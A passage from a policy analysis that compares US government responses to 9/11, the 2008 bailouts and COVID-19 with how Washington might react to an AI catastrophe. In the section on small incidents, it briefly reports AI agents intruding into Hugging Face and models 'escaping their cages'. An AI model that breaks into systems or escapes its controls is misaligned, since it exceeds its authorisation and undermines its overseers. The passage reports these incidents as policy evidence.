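| Airline aid act | September 22, 2001 | 11 | Gave airlines cash and loan guarantees, and compensated victims |
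| Secret surveillance program | October 4, 2001 | 23 | Let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept some communications without warrants |
| USA PATRIOT Act | October 26, 2001 | 45 | Expanded surveillance and criminal law |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | November 19, 2001 | 69 | Created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) |
| Homeland Security Act | November 25, 2002 | 440 | Created the Department of Homeland Security |

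The government's response came seven days after the September 11 attacks, compared with 126 days after Sputnik. The Senate voted 98–0 and the House 420–1 to authorize force.

After the attacks, the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, began collecting some of Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 law appeared to require. It also collected bulk records of domestic calls. Bush did not ask Congress to authorize the program, and only a few members knew about it before The New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005.

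Agreement in Congress did not last long. The Senate voted 100–0 in October to make airport screeners federal employees, but House Republicans preferred private contractors, and the two chambers did not agree until mid-November. Bush opposed a homeland security department until June 2002, and then a dispute over its employees' union rights delayed the law until after the midterm elections. The department did not absorb most of its 22 agencies until March 2003.

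Most of these steps were regulation, but the government went further with airport screening. Within a year, federal employees replaced private companies' screeners at nearly every commercial airport, while the airlines stayed in private hands. Unlike the seized railroads and steel mills, airport screening did not go back to its former operators after the emergency.

### Policy windows and focusing events

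In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for why a government can ignore a proposal for years and then adopt it within weeks. In his account, the problems officials consider urgent, the proposals specialists keep revising, and the political mood change more or less independently. Sometimes an event or an election brings them together and opens a "policy window", when an advocate with a finished proposal can attach it to a newly urgent problem. The window closes when attention moves on. In early 2001 Hart and Rudman had a problem and a proposal, but the political mood did not favor acting on them.

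Thomas Birkland studies the focusing events that open policy windows. His criteria include that the events are fairly rare and that the public learns about them at about the same time as officials do. The definition does not depend on what the government does next, so an event can't be excluded just because no law followed it. Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, treats September 11 as a focusing event but warns that an open window does not guarantee policy change. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing also fits his definition and opened a window, but very little policy change followed.

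Aviation security shows that earlier events can matter without producing much law. A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, and in 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island. Many people suspected another bomb, though investigators eventually blamed the fuel tank. After each disaster, experts and members of Congress argued about screening passengers and baggage, so by September 2001 they had already debated most of the options.

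### Old drafts in a new law

The PATRIOT Act is the best evidence that Congress acted when it did because of the crisis but took much of what it passed from existing drafts. Attorney General John Ashcroft delivered the administration's proposal to senators on September 19, eight days after the attacks. Senator Patrick Leahy, who negotiated the Senate's version, described the origins of much of it in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001).

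In May 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases and a legal definition of domestic terrorism. The Senate set his amendment aside in a largely party-line vote. Ashcroft, then a Republican senator, voted against it, and his colleague Orrin Hatch said the wiretap laws should not expand "any further". The 2001 bill, which Ashcroft and Hatch both supported, contained a very similar definition of domestic terrorism.

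Leahy traced the section on biological weapons to an earlier bill by Senator Joe Biden, and the changes to the hacking law to a bill the Senate had passed in the previous Congress. A fund to reimburse the Justice Department for counterterrorism came from an August 2001 bill. Roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, had been legal in criminal cases since 1986, and the new bill extended them to foreign intelligence.

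The Senate had moved even faster on a smaller measure. According to Wong's draft article *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (2005), senators passed the Combating Terrorism Act as an amendment to a spending bill on September 13, after about half an hour of debate. Most of its provisions came from earlier commissions or from requests that police and intelligence officials had made for years. Wong says the Senate had passed nearly half of them a year and a half before, but the senator whose speech he cites claimed only that "some" had passed.

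Some of what Congress passed had little to do with September 11. Leahy, who represented Vermont, got authority to triple the number of border staff in the states along the Canadian border, and he added improvements to a crime victims' fund that he had been promoting the day before the attacks. The executive branch did the same without legislation. In October, Ashcroft told agencies to be more willing to refuse requests for government records. According to LCHR, a human rights group, officials had planned this policy well before the attacks.

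Critics saw the law's history as a scandal. *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a law professor's opinion article for the History News Network, says that many observers described the act as a collection of extreme proposals that lawmakers had repeatedly rejected. Wong blames the administration, but goes too far in considering the act entirely its creation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*, Congress made substantial changes and additions to the Justice Department's draft. Among the examples in Leahy's speech, the senators shortened the administration's list of more than 40 crimes that counted as terrorism, which was broad enough to cover a teenager who damaged NASA's website by flooding it with messages.

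The PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security grew out of proposals drafted before the attacks, as the education act passed after Sputnik had grown out of earlier drafts. But White House lawyers wrote the authorization of military force after the attacks. Old bills are therefore a poor guide to the military or secret action that might follow an AI disaster.

### Who expects an AI 9/11

Some of the people preparing for an AI disaster work at the companies that might cause it. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve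 months. OpenAI told Curi that it rehearses such scenarios but does not consider them inevitable.

The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI after such an event but would find it hard to do. Datacenter construction props up the economy, and anyone can already download capable models. Curi reports that the executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but are educating members of Congress to shape the laws Washington would turn to afterwards. In Kingdon's terms, they are preparing for a policy window. Some Democrats already want to ban superintelligence or pause advanced AI, and a bipartisan bill would require a kill switch on advanced systems, although experts doubt that anyone could switch them all off.

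The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article whose title echoes the warnings of 2001, predicts a slower response, in which officials wait for serious harm before holding hearings, appointing a commission and imposing requirements. To prevent this, it proposes a federal council that would meet weekly to piece together weak signals of danger. The government already had a counterterrorism group to do that in 2001, but it lacked the political support to impose burdens on airlines and travelers because of a threat that nobody could confirm.

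Writers who want to stop the development of superintelligence are more doubtful that a disaster would help them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "warning shot" for a harmful event, short of human extinction, that might persuade people to act. The essay argues that, to succeed, the event must happen early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people and look like the work of AI. People must then turn against AI development itself, and a workable policy must be ready. An engineered pandemic would probably fail because investigators might never establish that AI had helped to make the pathogen. A cyberattack on vital services would do better, but the essay expects the anger to turn into demand for AI defenses. It concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

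*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. Its example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. The AI labs then argue that the real problem was who had the technology, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. In this scenario, the government subsidizes the labs or leaves them alone, though opponents of superintelligence had hoped it would shut them down.

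The blog post *Warning shots* argues that the government does not need a disaster to act on AI, and that September 11 is the wrong kind of case for predicting its response. It says that politicians could wait for earlier disasters before acting because their own lives were not clearly at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The 1995 intelligence estimate is awkward for this argument, because it named the White House and the Capitol as possible targets, and the people who worked there still did little. Self-interest moves politicians to act only if they believe that a threat is real and close.

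### A domestic company and a disputed cause

The FBI published the hijackers' names three days after the attacks. They were foreigners who had died committing mass murder, and al-Qaeda, the group behind them, had declared war on the United States. Members of Congress had no constituents' jobs to protect when they acted against it. An AI disaster might have a much less obvious culprit. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that nobody had yet confirmed whether AI played a part.

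Knowing that a criminal used AI would not settle who was to blame. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. If this happened to American banks, senators could blame China, the companies that release models for anyone to download, Anthropic, or the banks, and would propose different bills depending on whom they blamed.

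The government may also blame the wrong target. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq in the name of the war on terrorism, although the 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda attack America.

The Oklahoma City bombing is a better guide to a disaster with a domestic culprit. Timothy McVeigh, an American army veteran, killed 168 people in the April 1995 attack. Congress passed an antiterrorism law a year later, without the wiretap powers that Lieberman wanted. The smaller death toll and divided government may each explain part of the difference. But the case shows that mass murder on American soil does not guarantee a new surveillance law within weeks.

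Even after September 11, the government was lenient with the American industries involved, since it needed them to keep working. Airlines were responsible for the passenger screening that failed to stop the hijackers, but Congress gave them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks. Phone companies helped the NSA with its secret surveillance program, and in 2008 Congress protected them from the resulting lawsuits.

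The government would need AI companies too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, finds that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. If a model caused a disaster, officials would probably have to ask the company that built it what had gone wrong. Companies could use that dependence to get terms like those the airlines got, though officials would have far less sympathy for a company whose own system had killed people than for an airline whose crews had died.

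The government responded more quickly and modestly to a cyberattack in 2021. Criminals held Colonial Pipeline's billing systems to ransom, and the company stopped delivering fuel to the southeastern states, which led to panic buying and shortages. Twenty days after the attack, the TSA, which also has authority over pipelines, ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks to the government. It didn't need a new law because the 2001 act had already given it that power. If an AI-assisted attack hit a power company or a bank, the industry's regulator might well do the same, and its order would apply to the victims rather than to the AI company.

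### More AI in government

After September 11, the government relied heavily on surveillance of phones and the internet, which the hijackers had used to organize their plot. In 2002 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal records for suspicious patterns. It alarmed people across the political spectrum, and Congress stopped its funding in 2003, though work on some of its tools continued elsewhere.

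Forecasters should therefore consider that a disaster might lead the government to use more AI. According to Curi, many cybersecurity professionals already think that only AI can defend against rogue AI. An administration that sees China as the greater danger would have another reason to accelerate. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but worried about what would happen if the United States failed to win.

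The analyst Anton Leicht worries about who would hold the resulting power. In *Locked Down*, he recommends dividing it in advance between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies, so that a hurried reaction to a security scare would do less damage. The surveillance program supports his advice, because a few officials designed it in about three weeks and most of Congress learned of it four years later.

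### Small incidents need not add up

Some people hope that a series of smaller AI accidents will gradually persuade Washington to act. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill switch bill, is using such accidents to argue for it. His office's *AI models are escaping their cages* describes the summer's incidents as warning shots, including the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code.

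The attacks of 1993, 1998 and 2000 are evidence against this hope. They came from the same movement and grew more ambitious, yet each led to a limited response, and officials learned to live with a certain level of terrorism. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts the same for cyberattacks, since people who have read about increasingly severe ones for years may never be shocked. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and few people outside the security profession remember it.

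The earlier attacks did, however, lead to commissions, hearings and failed bills that Congress drew on when it finally wanted to act. The smaller AI incidents of 2026 may have the same delayed effect. Lieu's kill switch bill could fail this year and still become a section of a much longer law passed in the weeks after a disaster, whether or not a kill switch would have prevented the disaster.

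## The 2008 bailouts

Congress gave airlines cash and loan guarantees eleven days after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the government offered similar help on a much larger scale to banks, mortgage companies, an insurer and two carmakers, and this time it usually took shares in return.

Before the 2008 crisis, lenders gave mortgages to people who could not repay them, and banks bundled the mortgages into securities that they sold to investors around the world. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms had lost the most, so lenders refused to lend to any firm they suspected of large losses.

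### From Bear Stearns to General Motors

| Date | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 16, 2008 | The Federal Reserve helps JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and later lends about $29 billion | An emergency lending clause of 1932 |
| September 7 | Regulators take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A law of July 30, 2008 |
| September 15 | Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, files for bankruptcy | None, because the government offers no money |
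| September 16 | The Federal Reserve agrees to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for 79.9 percent of the company | The 1932 clause |
| September 29 | The House rejects a $700 billion rescue program, 228–205 | None |
| October 3 | Congress passes a revised program and President George W. Bush signs it | The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act |
| October 14 | The Treasury announces that it will buy up to $250 billion of bank shares | The same act |
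| December 19 | Bush announces $17.4 billion in loans to General Motors (GM) and Chrysler | The same act |

Officials let Lehman fail and rescued AIG a day later. They later said Lehman had too little collateral for a legal loan, which critics dispute. AIG had sold insurance against mortgage losses to many of the world's largest banks, so its failure would have hit all of them at once.

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke asked congressional leaders for help on September 18. Two Treasury officials had already sketched a plan to buy mortgage assets in a memo that April. The Treasury's first draft of the bill was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. When the House rejected the bill, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 778 points, about 7 percent. The Senate added tax cuts and higher deposit insurance,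 and enough House members changed their votes to pass the bill four days after the first vote.

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had told Congress that he would buy bad mortgage assets. Within two weeks of the bailout law's passage, he announced that the Treasury would buy shares in banks instead, because it was quicker. In December the Senate blocked a separate loan for the carmakers, so President Bush lent them money from the bank bailout program. A forecaster who relied on the debate in Congress would have predicted the wrong form of intervention and the wrong list of companies.

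The trigger lag, counted from Lehman's failure, was one day for Federal Reserve money and 18 days for a law from Congress. The Federal Reserve could act overnight because it already had the power and the money, whereas Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson needed Congress. The warning lag was about eight years, from around 2000 to full-scale action in 2008. Around the start of that period, Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, urged Chairman Alan Greenspan to send examiners into the firms that made the riskiest mortgages, but Greenspan opposed the idea.

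The main regulatory law, the Dodd–Frank Act, was signed 674 days after Lehman failed, on July 21, 2010. It created a consumer finance bureau, regulated much of the trade in derivatives and set up a procedure for closing large financial firms. Ten big banks had received permission to repay the Treasury a year earlier, so the government had already given up its leverage over them as a shareholder.

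### What the government owned and when it sold

| Company | Largest federal stake | Last shares sold | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | About 34 percent | December 2010 | Gain of about $12 billion |
| AIG | 92 percent | December 2012 | Gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors | 61 percent | December 2013 | Loss of about $11 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The right to buy 79.9 percent | Not sold by the end of 2025 | $301 billion received for $191 billion of aid |

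The Treasury also bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote, in about 700 banks. It invested roughly $205 billion and got back more than $225 billion. The whole $700 billion program paid out about $443 billion and cost taxpayers about $31 billion, roughly what it gave to struggling homeowners.

Officials used their shares to choose who ran the companies, but mostly left their products alone. Paulson replaced AIG's chief executive, and the new managers sold off foreign insurance businesses to repay the government. In March 2009 President Barack Obama's advisers forced GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. They then took the company through a 40-day bankruptcy and chose much of its new board. Obama promised not to run GM day to day, and the Treasury voted its shares only on matters such as electing directors.

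AIG and GM count as nationalizations, though the government sold enough GM shares in November 2010 to become a minority owner. The bank bailouts count as ownership stakes instead. Fannie and Freddie were still under federal control 17 years after regulators took them over. They earned money for the Treasury, and Congress could not agree on what should replace them. They are at least one precedent for a scenario in which the government still controls an AI company after a decade.

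Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued over the government's 79.9 percent stake in the company. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares, but he awarded no damages because shareholders would have lost everything in a bankruptcy. An appeals court threw out the ruling against the government in 2017, holding that only AIG itself could sue. If an AI company gave up shares for rescue money, its owners would have similar trouble proving a loss.

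### What the bailouts would predict for AI

If the government's response to AI follows the pattern of 2008, officials will do little until a large company is about to fail. They will then provide loans or guarantees to gain time, within days if an agency already has the authority. They will take shares in companies whose failure would cause others to fail, replace some of the managers, and usually sell the shares within five years. New rules will come long after the bailouts.

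On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, investors and perhaps the government to help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop". A federal guarantee would make borrowing cheaper, because taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI could not. Friar soon took back the word "backstop", and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its datacenters. David Sacks replied for the White House that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that at least five American companies were building frontier models and that others would take the place of one that failed.

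A government's promise not to intervene is weak evidence of what it will do in a crisis. On the day Lehman failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told reporters that he had never considered it appropriate to put taxpayers' money at risk to save the bank. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG the next day.

### Federal stakes without a crisis

The government has since begun to buy shares in companies that are not about to collapse. In August 2025 it agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* reports that $5.7 billion of this came from grants that Intel had won under the 2022 semiconductor law but not yet received. The other $3.2 billion came from a federal program for secure chips. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that Intel described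 the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government got far less formal control over Intel than over AIG.

Intel's directors did not feel free to refuse. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers disclosed through a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the finance chief was also advised that "rejection will have consequences". The full meeting notes remain sealed. Paulson pressed nine bank chiefs in much the same way in October 2008. His talking points warned that regulators would make them take the government's capital if they declined it. But Congress had approved Paulson's money for a financial rescue, whereas it had not intended Intel's grants to affect the company's ownership.

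CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The companies range from Intel to small mining firms. In U.S. Steel, the government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS that the administration had improvised this portfolio without legislation. He also objected to the government owning shares in some companies while regulating the markets they compete in.

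The government may not sell its stakes as it did after the 2008 bailouts. Officials then were reluctant to own GM, but the Intel stake had risen to $36 billion by April 2026, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. President Trump said in May that he should have asked for more. A president who is pleased with a profitable stake has little reason to sell it after four or five years.

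*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Altman suggested giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Under the proposal, other leading developers would give equal stakes, and a government fund would hold them all. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. In April, OpenAI had also proposed a "public wealth fund" to share the gains from AI with the public. Trump has called federal stakes in large AI companies "a beautiful thing".

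AIG gave the government shares in 2008 because it needed cash to survive the week, whereas a healthy company that offers shares is seeking goodwill. But the offer could make a later rescue more likely. An opinion column, Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), asks whether the government would let a company fail if taxpayers owned part of it. The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports this worry. The government had no legal duty to guarantee their debts, but investors lent to them at low interest rates because they assumed it would cover the debts anyway, and in 2008 it did.

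### Trump and Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was in no danger of bankruptcy when Trump intervened in the company. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, over extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman whom US officials suspected of having worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied this, and the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Share prices in Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* imply that Nvidia had lost nearly half its value since its October peak. The S&P 500 fell for seven straight trading days.

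Trump began working for Huang's return almost at once. According to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*, Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped persuade the directors, who had said only days earlier that they did not intend to reinstate him. Nvidia announced his return on November 23. Its shares rose more than 31 percent that day, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reports that Nvidia acknowledged its board had relied on advice from senior officials in concluding that Huang posed no security risk.

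When asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, Trump answered "Probably so" but added that the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). He also feared that a Chinese company would hire Huang.

The trigger lag was eleven days, shorter than the 18 that Congress needed in 2008, and the government spent nothing and issued no order. The intervention fits none of the forms listed at the start, because Trump relied only on persuasion and the board's knowledge of what an angry president could do. Obama's team had removed GM's chief executive as a condition of federal money, whereas Trump restored Nvidia's when the government owned no shares in the company. The episode supports the 2008 analogy on speed, since a president moved within days when one company was dragging down the whole market. It is less useful for predicting what another president would do,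 because Trump is close to Huang and his own Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says that outside managers control them.

A federal stake in Nvidia was only an idea in early December. Trump told CNBC that he would have loved one but worried about lawsuits, and Semafor reported that senior officials wanted people to take the idea seriously. The government could not get a stake as it did with Intel, by converting grants, because Nvidia has received no comparable grants. Congress might also object. On December 3 senators of both parties questioned Huang for nearly four hours, and CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* quotes an analyst who thought the senators had cast doubt on how long Huang would keep his job.

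### Would an AI company's failure spread?

Most AI scenarios involve highly successful companies, so the 2008 bailouts of failing ones are of little use for predicting how officials would treat a lab on the verge of superintelligence. In *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essays, the government steps in because a lab is about to have more power than a private company should. Such a lab has money and can refuse a deal, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, whereas AIG had hours to find cash. The bailouts apply to a future in which AI companies cannot earn enough to cover what they and their suppliers have borrowed. Both situations could occur at once, with the technology advancing quickly while one overextended company fails.

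An AI lab differs from a bank in how it raises money and in what would happen if it failed. Banks and investment firms borrow money that lenders can demand back at short notice, and invest it in assets that take time to sell. When lenders panicked in 2008, firms had to sell mortgage securities quickly, which pushed down prices and damaged other firms that held the same ones. An AI lab raises much of its money by selling shares, and shareholders cannot demand their money back. If it failed, a competitor could buy its models and hire its researchers. Sacks relied on this last point in his reply to OpenAI.

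The telecommunications bust supports his view. WorldCom, a phone and internet company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with more than $100 billion in assets, the largest American bankruptcy until then. The government did not rescue it. The company shed much of its debt in court, kept its network running and later became part of Verizon. Leading AI labs may also be financially stronger than their critics think. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

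People who fear a wider crisis worry mainly about the lenders, utilities and chip suppliers behind the labs. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, agrees to rent a datacenter for $8 billion a year. The builder borrows $30 billion to build it and owes its lenders $6 billion a year. Larkfield then goes bankrupt, and a rival takes over its models and its lease but pays only $5 billion a year, because many chips are now idle. Larkfield's technology has survived and the building is in use, but the builder is $1 billion short every year. The lenders will lose money, and they may refuse to finance the next ten datacenters, including those of healthy companies.

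Some existing AI financing arrangements could similarly spread one company's losses to others. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to finance a datacenter in Louisiana, with about $27 billion of debt that the venture rather than Meta owes. Meta can leave its lease after four years, though it might then have to compensate investors. The local utility is building gas plants for the site that could run for 30 years or more, while Meta's electricity contract lasts 15 years. If Meta left and nobody replaced it, the utility's other customers could end up paying. Nvidia is exposed too, because it has invested in companies that buy its chips. If one of them failed, Nvidia would lose both sales and the value of its investment.

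Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, projects that AI investment could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, about 3.6 percent of the economy. Casar's (2026) draft House resolution against bailouts states that AI-related firms already owe trillions of dollars, much of it to private lenders who disclose little. It attributes as much as 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022 to AI-related stocks, and puts one company's market value at about 16 percent of GDP. The resolution is a work of advocacy, and people outside the industry can't easily check its debt figure because many of the financing terms are secret. In 2008, it was similarly unclear who held the bad mortgages.

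The losses would probably spread more slowly than in 2008. Private credit funds usually lock up their investors' money for years and borrow much less than Lehman did, so they would not have to sell everything in a week. The damage could spread faster through the stock market. After Huang's resignation, economists worried that a continued fall in stock prices would make wealthy households spend less and slow the economy. If the analogy with 2008 holds for AI, a rescue would therefore be more likely to go to an insurer, a cloud company or a chipmaker than to a lab. Forecasters who watch only OpenAI and Anthropic for signs of a federal takeover could miss such a rescue.

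### The memory of 2008

Many voters concluded from 2008 that the government had saved bankers and abandoned homeowners. Politicians who remember this are trying to rule out a repeat before any AI company has asked for help. On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution with eleven other House Democrats. It opposes emergency loans, purchases of shares and "golden parachutes" for the executives of insolvent AI firms, and asks for aid to workers and pension holders instead (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). The resolution is not binding, but Democrats won control of Congress days later, and Manríquez, in *'Let Them Fail'* (2026), expects Waters to chair the committee that oversees banking.

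Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution, and Senator Elizabeth Warren spent the autumn comparing AI borrowing to the years before 2008, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Some conservatives agree. The Townhall columnist who criticized OpenAI's offer urged Republicans to adopt the Democrats' position.

Congress has also made it harder to repeat some of the 2008 rescues. Under Dodd–Frank, the Federal Reserve needs the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending, must lend through programs open to many borrowers, and cannot lend to an insolvent company, so it could not legally make the AIG loan again. The Treasury's power to buy assets and shares under the 2008 act ended in October 2010. A president who wanted to rescue a single AI company would have to ask Congress or stretch some other law.

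Voter anger about bailouts may push officials toward less visible kinds of help. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow a distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules. They accuse the administration of covert bailouts, citing a signal from securities regulators in the summer of 2026 that effectively exempted some datacenter debt from important requirements. Their definition is too broad for forecasting because it counts a permitting bill, which had passed the Senate but not the House, as a rescue of AI companies. Still, when voters are angry about bailouts, officials can change rules more easily than they can give companies money.

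The failure of Silicon Valley Bank gives some idea of how the memory of 2008 affects the government's response to an emergency. Regulators closed the bank, where many technology startups kept their cash, on March 10, 2023. Two days later the government promised to protect every depositor, including those far above the legal insurance limit, but let the shareholders lose their money and removed the managers. Officials avoided the word "bailout", yet they acted over a weekend to stop the damage from spreading. An AI rescue on this model would protect a failed company's lenders and customers and wipe out its owners. Casar's resolution conflicts with part of this model because it opposes bailouts of both AI companies and financial institutions that fail through their exposure to AI. However, the resolution has no legal force, and in 2008 the House passed a bailout four days after rejecting one.

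## The COVID-19 pandemic

In 2008 the House at first voted down a $700 billion financial rescue program. In March 2020 Congress approved about three times as much to deal with the pandemic, and no senator voted against it. Scenario writers who expect the government to neglect AI for years and then respond on a huge scale often have the March 2020 response in mind.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recalls his despair in late February 2020, when infections were growing exponentially and almost nobody took them seriously. All he could do was buy masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks of the shutdown, Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP, a response he calls "late, crude, blunt" but dramatic. The stock market's collapse made many people take the virus seriously, and he thinks companies worth $10 trillion will make people take AI seriously. Fortune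 (2025) reports that he uses the comparison to argue that only a few people understood what exponential growth meant in early 2020, and that only a few hundred, including him, understand AI now.

He is right about the size of the spending, since $2.2 trillion was about a tenth of the economy. But people who correctly predicted a disaster remember it better than people who predicted one that never came. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, President Gerald Ford began a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the shot, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign when some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. A forecaster who looks only at 2020 leaves out this case, in which the government acted early on a threat that did not materialize.

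### From Wuhan to the first vaccine

Health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019. On January 3, the head of China's disease control agency discussed the cluster with Robert Redfield, his American counterpart.

| Date in 2020 | Days after January 3 | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 28 | Health secretary and president | Declared a public health emergency and barred most foreigners who had recently been in China |
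| March 6 | 63 | Congress and president | Provided $8.3 billion for the health response |
| March 13 | 70 | President | Declared a national emergency |
| March 15 | 72 | Federal Reserve | Cut its main interest rate to near zero |
| March 19 | 76 | California | Issued the first statewide stay-at-home order |
| March 27 | 84 | Congress and president | Passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act |
| March 27 | 84 | President | Invoked the DPA to make GM build ventilators |
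| May 15 | 133 | President | Announced Operation Warp Speed, a vaccine program |
| December 11 | 343 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech |

The warning lag, counted from January 3, 2020, to the CARES Act, was twelve weeks. The comparable lag was 38 months for the Manhattan Project and more than six years for the response to al-Qaeda. But experts had warned of a pandemic long before the Wuhan outbreak, and President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic flu in 2005. Counted from that strategy, the lag was more than fourteen years. General warnings about AI resemble the 2005 strategy, so a scenario writer should use the twelve-week figure only after officials learn of a specific danger that is already spreading.

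No single event changed officials' minds. If the trigger was the first death that officials reported in the United States, on February 29, the national emergency declaration came 13 days later and the CARES Act 27 days later. Falling stock prices may have mattered as much. Stocks had their worst week since 2008 at the end of February and fell much further in March.

### Who shut the country down

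What looked like a single, sudden government response to COVID-19 came from several government bodies with different powers. Congress provided money through the CARES Act, which gave most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and offered small businesses loans that they did not have to repay if they kept their workers.

The Federal Reserve promised on March 23 to buy as much government debt as needed to calm the markets, and for the first time offered to buy corporate bonds. Congress added $454 billion to cover losses on such lending. At the signing ceremony Trump called the CARES Act a $6.2 trillion bill, according to Brownstone Institute's *Covid Response at Five Years* (2025). That figure included about $4 trillion that the Federal Reserve might lend. The Fed lent only a small part of that, because the offer itself reassured investors.

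Trump restricted travel and declared emergencies, but he never ordered Americans to stay at home. His March 16 guidelines only advised them to avoid groups of more than ten people. The binding orders came from governors, mayors and county health officials, who closed schools, restaurants and offices. About forty states ordered residents to stay at home, while a few, including South Dakota and Iowa, never did. On April 13 Trump claimed total authority over when the states would reopen, and three days later he told the governors to decide for themselves. Many people had stopped going out before any official told them to.

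A scenario in which the president closes the country's AI labs "as in 2020" therefore assumes he would use a power that he did not use then. States could restrict AI, and California could do more than the others because several leading labs are headquartered there. But some states are moving in the opposite direction. *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) praises a Montana law that limits restrictions on residents' use of AI and reports that other states are considering similar bills.

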